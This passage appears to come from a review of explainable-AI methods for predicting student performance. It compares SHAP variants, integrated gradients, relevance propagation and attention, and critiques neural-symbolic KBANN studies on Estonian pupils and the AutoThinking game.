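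More data would not settle the choice, because when x1 and x2 always agree, the functions x1, x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 give the same output for every possible student. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, prove that a function of binary features splits uniquely into parts for single features and their combinations if every combination of values can occur. When some combinations never occur, as with a copied feature, they report that there is no canonical split.

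### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP can compute exact Shapley values for tree ensembles without going through every set of features, for two reasons. First, an ensemble's output is the sum or average of its trees' outputs, so the trees' Shapley values can be added or averaged too. Second, whether a student reaches a given leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it, so a leaf at depth six involves at most six features. The running time grows with T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For 300 trees of depth six with up to 64 leaves each, this product is about 690,000, whether there are 13 features or 500.

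TreeSHAP offers two ways to handle absent features. The interventional option replaces them with values from a background sample of students. The path-dependent option follows both branches when it reaches a split on an absent feature and weights each branch by the share of training students who took it, so it needs no background sample.

People often describe the path-dependent option as true to the data, but this is only partly right. In the example with the copied feature, a tree that tests only x1 gives x2 a score of 0 under this option, which is the answer that is true to the model. When a tree tests both of two correlated features, the answer depends on their order. Suppose that of 100 students, 40 do both the homework and the lab, 40 do neither, 10 do only the homework and 10 do only the lab. The baseline is 0.6. For a student who did only the lab, the scores are:

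| Method | Homework | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −0.05 | +0.45 |
| Observational | −0.20 | +0.60 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests homework first | −0.20 | +0.60 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests lab first | −0.05 | +0.45 |

The differences all come from the average prediction when only the missing homework is known. Half of all students attended the lab, so the interventional average is 0.5. Of the 50 students who skipped the homework, only 10 attended the lab, so the observational average is 0.2. A tree that tests homework first follows the "no homework" branch, where the training proportions also give 0.2. A tree that tests the lab first gives equal weight to "lab", which leads to a pass, and "no lab, no homework", which leads to a fail, so the average is 0.5. The path-dependent explanations therefore differ between the two trees, even though the trees make the same prediction for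 every student.

On real student data, the choice between the path-dependent and interventional options may matter less for overall rankings. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost on 13 features from two datasets of the tutoring platform ASSISTments and ran TreeSHAP with both options. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.989 on the 2012 data and 0.996 on the 2009 data, where 1 means identical order. The sizes of the scores were less consistent. On the 2009 data, switching from the path-dependent to the interventional option lowered the average size of the score for a student's past accuracy on the skill from 0.360 to 0.304 and raised that for response time from 0.291 to 0.308, so the two features swapped second and third place. These are averages over thousands of predictions, and the differences for a single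 student could be much larger.

### Split gain and permutation importance

Two older measures rank features for the model as a whole and cannot explain one student's prediction. The first, split gain, applies only to trees. A feature's split gain is the total (or average) reduction in error on the training data from the splits that use it. Because it describes the training process, it can be high for a feature that helped the model fit noise. It can also fall when a model is changed to rely more on the feature. Sarpong and Commey note that this cannot happen with TreeSHAP.

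Permutation importance, which works for any model, measures how much the accuracy or AUC drops when one column is shuffled, so that each student gets somebody else's attendance, for example. The drop shows how much the model's performance depends on the feature, which can differ from how much its predictions depend on it. If a model uses gender in a way that corrects as many predictions as it spoils, shuffling gender will leave the accuracy about the same, and gender will appear unimportant even if it changes many students' predictions. Shuffling also creates students with impossible combinations of feature values, as the interventional approach does. Padi and colleagues tested both measures against TreeSHAP by removing the top-ranked features and retraining, and the three rankings performed comparably.

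### Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP

Attribution methods for neural networks can use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. But the gradient at the student's own record can be misleading. If the output has levelled off near 1, a small change to any feature barely changes it, even if the features together raised it from 0.2.

Integrated gradients deals with this by following a straight line from a baseline record x′ to the student's record x and adding up the gradients on the way:

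IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Programs approximate the integral with a sum over points on the line, typically 20 to 300. The method does not work for ordinary decision trees, because their output is constant except for jumps at the thresholds, so the gradient is zero wherever it exists.

The choice of baseline can change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey use the example f = x1·x2 with the record (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. From (1, 0), x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1, because only x2 differs from the baseline. A baseline of zeros is a common default, but in student data it can describe an odd case, such as a student with a quiz average of 0 and attendance of 0 who logged in today (0 days since the last login).

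Gradient SHAP draws many baselines from the training data. For each one, it picks a random point on the line between the baseline and the student's record, computes the gradient there, and multiplies it by the difference between the record and the baseline. It then averages the results. Sarpong and Commey describe this as a sampling estimate of the Shapley value, but in general it estimates a different quantity. For example, if f = x1²·x2, the record is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), the Shapley values are 1/2 each because the output is zero unless both features are present. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 to x1 and 1/3 to x2 because the output responds more strongly to x1 along the line. With this baseline, Gradient SHAP would approach 2/3 and 1/3 as the number of samples grew, rather than the Shapley values.

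DeepSHAP, another variant for networks, passes differences from a reference record backwards through the layers. It is fast, but for most networks it only approximates the Shapley values.

### Relevance propagation and attention in knowledge tracing

Many knowledge-tracing networks take a student's sequence of answers as input, and an explanation has to divide the prediction among those answers. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

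R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj) · R_j.

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j, x_i is the value of input i and w_ij is the weight that connects input i to unit j. The unit in the earlier example computes 0.8 times the number of missed quizzes minus 0.3 times the hours of video. With three missed quizzes and two hours of video, the contributions are 2.4 and −0.6, which add up to 1.8. If the unit has a relevance of 0.9, the quizzes get 1.2 and the video gets −0.3. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores of the inputs add up to the output.

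The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel out. With 7.8 hours of video, the quizzes contribute 2.4 and the video contributes −2.34, which add up to 0.06. The quizzes therefore get 40 times the unit's relevance and the video gets −39 times. Variants of the rule add a small constant to the denominator or favour positive contributions. These choices change the explanation without changing the network, and under some rules an input that has no effect on the output can receive relevance.

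Attention weights require no extra calculation because networks that use them already compute them to make a prediction. Some knowledge-tracing networks, such as SAKT (Self-Attentive Knowledge Tracing), compute a weight for each earlier answer and use the weights to combine information from all of them. The answer with the largest weight did not necessarily matter most. Suppose the weights on three answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the network represents the first two answers by the same numbers because both were correct answers to similar problems. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 would then produce exactly the same prediction. Researchers have found such alternative weights in trained language models too. Others have fairly replied that an explanation can be informative without being the only one possible, but someone still has to test the weights before treating them as an explanation. A weight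 also does not show whether the answer raised or lowered the prediction.

These methods assign attribution scores to past answers, whereas TreeSHAP on a typical student model assigns them to named features such as response time, so the explanations are hard to compare directly. Padi and colleagues computed integrated gradients and attention weights for their networks but gave up on comparing them with TreeSHAP because the two kinds of scores shared only five broad themes, too few for an informative correlation.

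### Exact for trees, usually estimated for networks

| Method | Models | Exact or estimated | Stand-in for absent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Any | Estimated from random copies | Values in altered copies |
| KernelSHAP | Any | Exact only if it uses every set of features | Values from background students |
| TreeSHAP, interventional | Trees | Exact for the chosen background sample | Values from background students |
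| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | Trees | Exact | Proportions at each branch |
| Integrated gradients | Networks | Approximated by a sum | A chosen baseline record |
| Gradient SHAP | Networks | Estimated from random points | Baselines from the training data |

Tree ensembles have the advantage that two runs of TreeSHAP with the same model, student and settings give the same scores, while two runs of KernelSHAP on a network may differ because of sampling error, which can be serious. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the output of the SHAP software with exact values for small Boolean classifiers and found that even the order of the features almost never matched. Their exact values assume that all combinations of inputs are equally likely, so some of the mismatch may come from a different background distribution rather than from sampling.

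The advantage is one of degree, however, because feasibility depends on the number of inputs as well as the type of model. A network with 13 named features has only 8,192 sets of features to evaluate. With a background sample of 1,000 students, that takes about 8 million runs of the network for each student explained, which is a lot of computation but feasible for a small network. It is infeasible for a network that takes 100 past answers as separate inputs.

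Exact computation also doesn't determine what the scores should mean. In the example with 100 students, −0.05 and −0.20 are both exact scores for the same missing homework and the same predictions. An exact score can also be less informative than the model it describes. Someone reading a single tree can see that attendance matters only below a certain quiz average, but a list of scores leaves such conditions out. Nobody can read the conditions in an ensemble of 300 trees, though, so the scores may be the best summary available.

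### Same score, different behaviour

Suppose attendance is a model's only feature, the five levels in this table are equally common, and a student has 70%. Three decision trees give the following probabilities of passing:

| Attendance | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 70% (the student) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
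| 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of attendance | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Attending a few more lessons would not change tree A's prediction, but it would raise tree B's and lower tree C's. The Shapley value is the same for all three trees because, with a single feature, it equals the prediction minus the average prediction.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers every method that is complete (the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline) and linear (if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each score depends only on that feature's function). SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. For any two ways a model might respond to a feature near a student's record, such as rising and falling, a rich enough class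 of models contains one of each kind with the same score for that feature. Someone who sees only the scores therefore cannot be sure of doing better than guessing when telling the two kinds apart. Formally, specificity is at most 1 − sensitivity, where these are the worst-case rates of correct answers for the two kinds of model.

Neural networks meet the theorem's richness condition because they can represent any function made of connected straight pieces. Tree ensembles produce step functions, so the theorem as stated does not apply to them, but trees A, B and C show that they have the same problem. SHAP has both of the properties in question, and the theorem limits what people can infer from its scores. Other papers have misreported this result. Sarpong and Commey, for example, present it as a proof that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once.

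Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show whether the problem is common in practice. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then used the attribution scores to infer whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, probably because these concerned small changes around the original record. The experiments included no trees and no student data.

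As a remedy, they propose deciding what question to answer, then running the model on enough altered records to answer it. To learn whether better attendance would change a student's prediction, a school can enter attendance rates of 75%, 80% and 85% and compare the predictions. For a harder case, with ten features and a limit on how fast the output can change, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The method works for both neural networks and trees.

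*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticizes this result for relying on complex functions, and proves that attributions also fail for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It recommends scoring groups of features together. This would resolve the case of the copied attendance mark, because x1 and x2 together get 1/2 under both the interventional and the observational approach. However, the explanation would no longer show which of the two features the model uses.

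### Scores for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva make a different objection, which applies even to exact Shapley values. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and they regard any nonzero score for an irrelevant feature as misleading. By this standard, the score of −1/8 for the missing homework is misleading.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a more striking example. Its decision tree has four binary features and outputs 1 only if x1 = 0 and exactly one of the other three equals 1. We can think of it as flagging students who have no tutor and show exactly one of three warning signs. A student with no tutor and no warning signs is not flagged, and would not be flagged with a tutor either, so tutoring is irrelevant to the prediction. Yet tutoring (x1) has the largest Shapley value, at 0.1719,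 compared with −0.1198 for each warning sign. This is because the tree only flags students without a tutor, so knowing that a student has none doubles the average prediction from 3/16 to 3/8.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 61.72% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.90% an irrelevant feature had the highest score of all. These percentages overstate how often this happens in individual predictions, because a function counts if even one of its 16 inputs is affected. Their totals imply that an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10% of individual predictions and ranked first in about 0.16%. Functions learned from student data may also differ from the average of all possible functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such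 cases exist for any number of binary features, but does not establish how common they are in different kinds of functions.

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the critics hold the method to a standard it was never meant to meet. The rule that a useless feature gets zero applies to features that never change the average prediction, whatever other features are known. Relevance is narrower and depends on whether a feature is needed to guarantee one student's prediction. Having a tutor makes no difference for this student but does for others, and Shapley values take those others into account. When an earlier critique treated the existence of two versions of the Shapley value as a fatal problem, Chen and colleagues similarly argued that each version is meaningful for its own purpose.

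*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) criticizes the established definition of the Shapley value, on which SHAP is based. A better definition might avoid the problem, but Huang and Marques-Silva argue that one that respected relevance would probably be much harder to compute, even for simple models where the usual Shapley values are easy to compute. Their alternative score requires listing all the sufficient reasons for a prediction, which is impractical for complex models.

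The defenders seem to be right that the scores are correct answers to a question about averages, but students and teachers usually want to know what led to a particular prediction or what would change it. The critics' examples are a serious warning about using the scores for those purposes.

### Rankings that change after retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each trained model, stable across training runs, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. The core of the proof, which they verified with the proof checker Lean, relies on the Rashomon effect, in which two training runs can produce equally good models that rank attendance and logins in opposite orders. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models. If it puts either feature first, it is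 wrong about one of the models, and if it ties the two features, it is not complete.

When two features are correlated, how unevenly credit is split between them depends on how the model learns. In gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so the feature that the first tree happens to use leaves little for the other to explain. In an idealised analysis, Caraker and colleagues find that the first feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of the second, where ρ is the correlation between the two. This is about five times as much at a correlation of 0.9. A random forest trains its trees separately, and the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

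They recommend training at least 25 models, averaging their SHAP scores and reporting ties where the order is unclear. This shows more reliably which features are useful, but if a school uses only one of the models, the average may not explain why that model flagged a particular student. The theorem does not rule out a faithful ranking for a single fixed model, and it applies to decision trees as well as to networks.

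## Experiments comparing rule-based, neural and neural-symbolic models on student data

Theorems and small examples show how explanations can go wrong, but not what happens when researchers explain models of real students. Danial Hooshyar of Tallinn University and various co-authors have compared different kinds of model on student data in several published studies. They argue that neural-symbolic models predict better than ordinary networks and give more trustworthy explanations than SHAP or LIME.

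### Seven models of 453 pupils

The broadest comparison is the Estonian study by Hooshyar and colleagues, which used data on 453 pupils (225 boys) from 33 schools. The pupils took a web-based assessment in Grade 3 and the national mathematics test in Grade 7. Each model received a pupil's gender and 22 measures from the assessment. Six measures concerned motivation, such as whether pupils learn because it is fun (autonomous motivation) or to avoid shame and punishment (controlled motivation). Seven concerned cognition, including attention and memory for words. Six concerned metacognition, meaning pupils' judgements about their own learning, such as how useful they consider rehearsal. The remaining three measured what pupils had learnt during the assessment.

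None of the 22 inputs was a mathematics score. The pupils did ten calculations, but from that task the models received only how often each pupil clicked for help and whether the pupil chose to continue. Hooshyar and colleagues describe earlier mathematical skill as the most important factor in later mathematical development, so all the models probably lacked their best predictor.

The national test had 31 tasks on facts and procedures and 17 on concepts, and the models predicted performance on each part separately. For each part, Hooshyar and colleagues divided the pupils into low and high performers in two ways. The "balanced" version split them at the average, and the "imbalanced" version separated roughly the lowest quarter (125 pupils) from the other 328. The two versions therefore set different tasks, because finding pupils who are below average is not the same as finding those near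 the bottom.

The seven models were a decision tree, a rule list, a random forest of 100 trees, a kernel logistic regression, a Bayesian network (a graph of probabilistic links between variables), a neural network and a neural-symbolic hybrid called KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural network). Each cell in this table gives the accuracy, AUC and recall (the share of low performers that the model identified) on unseen pupils, in per cent.

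| Model | Factual, balanced | Factual, imbalanced | Conceptual, balanced | Conceptual, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 63 / 53 / 46 | 78 / 73 / 48 | 55 / 53 / 53 | 74 / 68 / 8 |
| Rule list | 67 / 65 / 46 | 76 / 69 / 32 | 56 / 51 / 49 | 74 / 54 / 24 |
| Random forest | 63 / 67 / 56 | 76 / 78 / 16 | 64 / 68 / 62 | 74 / 68 / 16 |
| Logistic regression | 64 / 70 / 54 | 74 / 75 / 32 | 60 / 70 / 56 | 69 / 65 / 48 |
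| Bayesian network | 67 / 70 / 41 | 78 / 75 / 36 | 56 / 64 / 69 | 72 / 62 / 12 |
| Neural network | 64 / 64 / 66 | 76 / 76 / 32 | 64 / 67 / 64 | 69 / 68 / 16 |
| Hybrid (KBANN) | 66 / 66 / 71 | 84 / 79 / 68 | 69 / 69 / 69 | 68 / 71 / 76 |

The hybrid's best result is for factual knowledge in the imbalanced version. The percentages fit a test set of 91 pupils, 25 of them low performers. The hybrid found 17 of these, the decision tree 12, the rule list and the neural network 8 each, and the forest only 4. But the forest ranked the pupils nearly as well as the hybrid, with an AUC of 78% against 79%. It found few low performers because its scores rarely fell on the "low" side of 0.5, the threshold Hooshyar and colleagues used for every model. With a different threshold, the forest would have found more low performers but also raised more false alarms.

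The hybrid also made many false alarms. For conceptual knowledge in the imbalanced version, it flagged about 42 pupils, of whom 19 were low performers. Its accuracy was 68%, lower than the 73% a model would get by flagging nobody. In the balanced version for factual knowledge, the rule list classified about 61 pupils correctly, the hybrid 60 and the neural network 58.

Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. With only 25 low performers, an AUC near 79% has a standard error of five or six percentage points, and all the results come from one split into training and test pupils. Some of the figures for logistic regression must also be wrong. Accuracy is a weighted average of the recalls for low and high performers, so it must lie between them, but for factual knowledge in the balanced version the paper reports an accuracy of 64% with recalls of 54% and 48%.

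A model's accuracy doesn't show whether its explanations are faithful, but it affects how useful a faithful explanation is. In the imbalanced version, Hooshyar and colleagues interpreted only the hybrid, reasoning that weak models may produce misleading patterns. That policy is sensible, but they should also have applied it to the balanced version's decision tree, whose AUC of 53% is close to guessing.

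### The features each model appeared to use

For factual knowledge in the balanced version, these features stood out:

| Model | Source of the explanation | Most prominent features |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Its branches | Words memorised, value placed on rehearsal, attention |
| Rule list | Its rules | Attention, memory, growth mindset, help-seeking |
| Random forest | Built-in importance scores | Controlled motivation, help-seeking, autonomous motivation |
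| Logistic regression | Its weights | Gender, heterogeneous thinking, attention |
| Bayesian network | Strength of its links | Attention, heterogeneous thinking, growth mindset |
| Neural network | KernelSHAP | Gender, identifying important information, heterogeneous thinking |
| Hybrid (KBANN) | Extracted weights | Learnt knowledge, metacognition, motivation, then cognition |

Growth mindset is the belief that ability can improve, and heterogeneous thinking is the variety of ways a pupil sorted a set of photos. According to SHAP, being a boy moved the neural network's prediction towards high performance. The network wrongly classified one low performer as high, and gender had the largest SHAP score for that prediction, at +0.19.

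Hooshyar and colleagues conclude that symbolic models, in which they include the tree, the rule list and the forest, relied mainly on cognition and motivation. They say that sub-symbolic models, which learn numerical relationships, relied more on gender, and that the hybrid used a broader and better-integrated set of factors.

The printed rules contradict part of this account. The third rule for factual knowledge applies only to boys and predicts high performance. In the list for conceptual knowledge, four rules test gender, and together they cover 72 of the 361 training pupils. Three of them predict high performance for boys and the fourth predicts low performance for girls. The rule list also used gender in the same direction as the neural network. Anyone who has the list can correct the paper's summary of it, but nobody can check the summary of the neural network in the same way, which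 is a good argument for readable models.

### Faithful rules that explain little

The list for factual knowledge has eleven rules and a final "else" clause, which predicts high performance for every pupil whom no rule covers. This clause applied to 110 of the 349 training pupils and was right for 59 of them, or 54%. Since 55% of all training pupils were high performers, the clause did no better than it would have on pupils chosen at random. It accounts for 51 of the list's 68 errors on the training data.

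If one of these pupils asked why the model expects them to do well, the answer would be "because none of the eleven rules applied". That answer is completely faithful, since nothing else in the list affects the prediction, but the pupil would not recognise it as a reason.

The model does not predict low performance if all five of the rules for it fail, so a program could extract a sufficient reason from those rules. Three conditions can be enough: an attention score above 0.360, a score above 0.562 for valuing effective reading strategies, and an autonomous motivation score of 0.812 or less, all on scales from 0 to 1. This reason is more informative than "else", but the last condition is odd because it means the model predicts success partly on the basis that the pupil does not enjoy learning too much.

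The eleventh rule predicts low performance for pupils with autonomous motivation above 0.812 and a score above 0.738 on the second word-memory task. On the original scales, these pupils rate their interest in learning above about 4.25 out of 5 and recognise at least 16 of 21 words. A teacher would find it absurd to predict low performance for keen pupils with good memories. But the model does use this rule for pupils not covered by the first ten, so the explanation is faithful even though it is implausible.

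The rule was right for all 13 training pupils it covered, but the program chose it after comparing many features and thresholds. There are 253 possible pairs of features, each with many possible thresholds, so some rules will fit the training data perfectly by chance, even though 13 pupils drawn at random from those still unclassified would all be low performers only about once in 9,000 tries.

The results on new pupils also suggest that the program learned a lot of noise. The list for factual knowledge was right for 81% of the training pupils but only 67% of the test pupils. For conceptual knowledge, the figures were 90% and 56%. The conditions in that second list are precise, and many have almost no exceptions in the training data, so a reader would probably trust them far too much.

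Plausibility can also influence how researchers interpret a faithful rule. Hooshyar and colleagues take the list of rules to show that strong autonomous motivation does not guarantee success if students lack cognitive skills. This fits the sixth rule, which combines high motivation with limited attention, but not the eleventh, which requires a good memory.

### Models and explanation methods varied together

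The seven models had different kinds of explanation, so the study cannot show whether a difference in features is due to the model or to the explanation method. Hooshyar and colleagues suggest that SHAP may have misrepresented the neural network, or that the models may have learned different things. They could have distinguished between these possibilities by running KernelSHAP on all seven models. If it had also ranked gender first for a model whose rules barely use gender, that would have been evidence against SHAP.

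The available evidence suggests that the models really did learn different things about gender. The logistic regression also gave gender a large weight, and that weight did not come from SHAP. Hooshyar and colleagues used a "dot" kernel, which makes the model an ordinary weighted sum of the features, so its weights show directly how it computes a prediction. They could have done a simple check on the neural network by changing each pupil's recorded gender, running the network again and counting how many predictions changed.

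Built-in explanations can be misread too. Hooshyar and colleagues write that positive weights in the logistic regression favour high performance, and that the weight is positive for gender and negative for attention. The data code girls as 1 and boys as 0, so being a girl and having poor attention would both favour high performance. SHAP and the rule lists indicate the opposite on both points. The signs probably refer to the "low" class, in which case the logistic regression is consistent with the other models and only the description is wrong.

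Another weakness is how the models are grouped. Hooshyar and colleagues classify models by how they represent knowledge, which makes random forests symbolic because they consist of explicit tests. They note that classifying by explainability would instead make forests sub-symbolic, and logistic regression and Bayesian networks symbolic. The contrast between the two families would then largely disappear, because logistic regression relied heavily on gender and the random forest did not.

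The choice of criterion also affects the accuracy comparison. For factual knowledge in the balanced version, the average AUC of the sub-symbolic models is about six points higher than that of the symbolic models under the first criterion, but only one point higher under the second. For conceptual knowledge, the gap shrinks only from ten points to eight. The boundary between symbolic and sub-symbolic models also differs between publications. *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats Bayesian knowledge tracing and a method based on logistic regression as symbolic.

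### Educational theory as a standard

Hooshyar and colleagues prefer the neural-symbolic model's explanation because it includes motivation, metacognition, cognition and learnt knowledge, in line with theories of self-regulated learning. They describe the result as a more "holistic and reliable" framework for understanding how students learn. But agreement with theory makes an explanation plausible and doesn't show that it faithfully describes how the model makes its predictions.

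Agreement with theory does not show that an explanation is faithful, although conflict with theory can be a useful warning, as with the eleventh rule. The study also did not measure how plausible teachers found the explanations. Hooshyar and colleagues judged the explanations on their own, and they recommend involving teachers in future work.

One of their arguments for the hybrid is also fairly weak. They infer that motivational and metacognitive factors play a crucial role because six of the hybrid's ten most important features for factual knowledge belong to those two groups. But so do 12 of all 23 features, so a random choice of ten would include about five.

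### How KBANN turns rules into a network and back

KBANN builds a neural network from rules that experts write before training. Hooshyar, Azevedo and Yang (2023) used it in *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Knowledge* to predict scores in AutoThinking, a game that teaches computational thinking. Under their three rules, a good final score requires mastery of programming concepts and skills, mastery of the concepts requires conditionals and loops, and mastery of the skills requires debugging, simulation and functions.

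The program creates a unit for the conclusion of each rule and connects it to the rule's conditions with large weights. It then sets a threshold that the unit reaches only if all the conditions hold. For example, with a weight of 4 on each link and a threshold of 6, the "concepts" unit turns on for a player who uses both conditionals and loops, because it receives 8, but not for a player who uses just one, because it receives only 4. The "skills" unit has three conditions, so a threshold of 10 has the same effect.

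At this point the network only applies the experts' rules. To let it learn more, KBANN adds extra hidden units, features that the rules do not mention, and links with weights close to zero between all units in neighbouring layers. Ordinary training then adjusts the weights to fit the data, which can strengthen the added links and weaken those that came from the experts' rules.

To recover rules afterwards, the program reads each unit as a condition of the form "the weighted sum of the inputs exceeds the threshold". It shortens these conditions by giving inputs with similar weights the same weight. For example, the extracted rule for concepts gives both conditionals and loops a weight of 3.00.

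After this simplification, the extracted rules only approximate the network, because its units respond gradually, whereas a rule is either satisfied or not, and the shared weights differ slightly from the original ones. Somebody therefore has to check how well the rules match the network. Pinto and Paquette's gaming detector avoids this problem by constraining the network during training so that people can read its weights directly.

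### Measuring the fidelity of extracted rules

Researchers usually check extracted rules for fidelity, meaning how closely the rules' predictions match the network's. TREPAN, an extraction program from the 1990s, trains a decision tree on a network's predictions instead of the true outcomes. It can also generate new cases and run them through the network, so it does not run out of data deep in the tree. NN2Rules, a more recent program, uses the network's weights to derive a rule list that matches the network's predictions on every possible input.

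Accuracy does not measure fidelity, because rules extracted from a network can be as accurate as the network and still explain it poorly. Suppose the network and the rules each classify 60 of 91 pupils correctly, and no pupil is misclassified by both. They then disagree about 62 pupils and agree about only 29, which is a fidelity of 32%.

High fidelity can also be uninformative if nearly all the predictions are the same. In the imbalanced version for factual knowledge, the Estonian neural network flagged about 13 of 91 pupils. A rule that flags nobody would match its predictions for the other 78, a fidelity of 86%, without using any feature. Researchers should compare fidelity with this baseline or report it separately for flagged pupils.

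NN2Rules is designed to match the network on every possible input, which is a much stronger standard than agreement on a sample. The earlier stand-in that replaced gender with attendance could not meet this standard, because the possible inputs include boys with perfect attendance. However, a rule list that reproduces a large network exactly may be far too long to read.

Neither the Estonian study nor the game study reports the fidelity of its extracted rules. Both present the rules as an account of how the hybrid reaches its predictions. This may be roughly right because the rules come from the hybrid's own weights, but the rules' predictions could still differ from the hybrid's in many cases. Comparing the two sets of predictions on the test data would have taken very little work.

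### How far the injected rules determine the extracted ones

If a network starts as a copy of the experts' rules, it may contain similar rules after training simply because training changed little. The Estonian hybrid's weights for conceptual knowledge in the balanced version suggest that training did change little. All six motivational measures have a weight of 0.81 on the "motivation" unit, all seven cognitive measures have a weight of 0.83 on the "cognition" unit, and the six metacognitive measures have weights between 0.82 and 0.84 on their unit. Every other feature has a weight below 0.04 on these three units.

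These nearly identical weights reflect how the researchers sorted the measures into groups, and the pupils' data seem to have had almost no influence on them. Hooshyar and colleagues nevertheless write that the hybrid gave them deeper insight into which factors matter most within each group. Any differences in importance must come mainly from weaker links elsewhere, such as those from the motivational, cognitive and metacognitive measures to the "learnt knowledge" unit, which range from 0.04 to 0.33.

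The data had more influence on the relative importance of the groups. For factual knowledge in the balanced version, learnt knowledge mattered most and cognition least among the four named groups. In the imbalanced version, cognition came first and metacognition fell from second place to last. The injected rules were the same in both versions, so this change must come from the data or from randomness in training. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show which, but the study reports only one hybrid for each version.

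The names of the units are another assumption. Hooshyar and colleagues found that an extra hidden unit, "head1", drew on measures of attention, thinking and reading, and named it "thinking level and information processing". The name may be apt, but it is their interpretation, just as "guess" is an interpretation of a parameter in Bayesian knowledge tracing.

A good control would be to inject wrong rules by assigning the measures to the four groups at random, then train the network and extract rules again. If the extraction returned the random groups and the accuracy stayed about the same, the original rules would not be evidence of how pupils learn. The original rules could still be faithful to the network, since a network uses the groups it is built on even when they are arbitrary.

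### Cheese and computational thinking

The game study makes stronger claims about faithfulness than its evidence supports. In AutoThinking, players steer a mouse through a maze using icons that represent programming commands. Hooshyar and colleagues used data from 427 players in five countries, of whom 364 had high final scores and 63 had low ones. They compared the neural-symbolic model with three ordinary neural networks. They also trained two of these networks on synthetic data to balance the high and low scorers.

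The hybrid's accuracy was 84.71%, compared with 83.53%, 82.35% and 83.53% for the three ordinary networks. These figures are consistent with a test set of 85 players, in which case the hybrid classified one more player correctly than the best ordinary networks. It identified 13 of the 16 low scorers, while the ordinary networks identified 12, 11 and 11. Predicting a high score for everyone would have been right for 81% of the players. The published version, *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Educational Knowledge* (Hooshyar, Azevedo and Yang, 2024), reports the same results.

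Hooshyar and colleagues claim that the ordinary networks relied on a spurious correlation and that the hybrid avoided it. The number of small pieces of cheese a player collected correlated with the final score at 0.887 in the training data and 0.632 in the test data. LIME ranked it the most important feature for the ordinary networks. The researchers regard this as a bias because players can collect cheese by moving at random, without using loops or conditionals.

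But the networks were trained to predict the final score, and the game awards points for moving through tiles that are not empty. Cheese is therefore a sensible predictor of the score, even if it is weak evidence of computational thinking. The mistake is using the score to measure that skill. An explanation that identifies cheese as important could be completely faithful, and it would be useful because it reveals this mistake.

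It is unclear whether LIME was faithful here. The network confidently predicted that one low scorer would score high. LIME's scores for this student were +0.465 for small cheese, +0.204 for arrows, −0.581 for hitting walls and −0.162 for conditionals. These add up to −0.074, which points slightly towards a low score. The constant in LIME's formula or features missing from the list could explain the mismatch, but the study does not report how closely the formula fitted the network.

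The hybrid's extracted rules also cast doubt on the claim that it avoided the correlation. With rounded weights, the rule for a high final score is

4.64 < 2.42 · (head 2 + head 3) + 2.00 · skills + 1.77 · head 1 + 0.83 · concepts.

The three heads are hidden units that were not in the experts' rules. If each unit is either on (1) or off (0), heads 2 and 3 together contribute 4.84, which is enough for a high prediction, while skills and concepts together contribute only 2.83, which is too little. The trained hybrid therefore no longer follows the injected rule that mastery of skills and concepts leads to a high score. In heads 2 and 3, big pieces of cheese have the largest weight (0.85) and small pieces have the next largest positive weight (0.10), while using functions has a negative weight.

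The rules are also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the features. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, the inputs to the "skills" rule total at most 6.71, so they cannot reach its threshold of 8.52. If the features are raw counts, the average player's 63 small pieces of cheese contribute about 13, which can satisfy the rule without any debugging, simulation or functions. The same cheese would contribute about 15 to the "concepts" rule, whose threshold is 4.61. Hooshyar and colleagues read the weights as evidence that the hybrid respects the educational rules, but whether the weights support that reading depends on the scale of the inputs.

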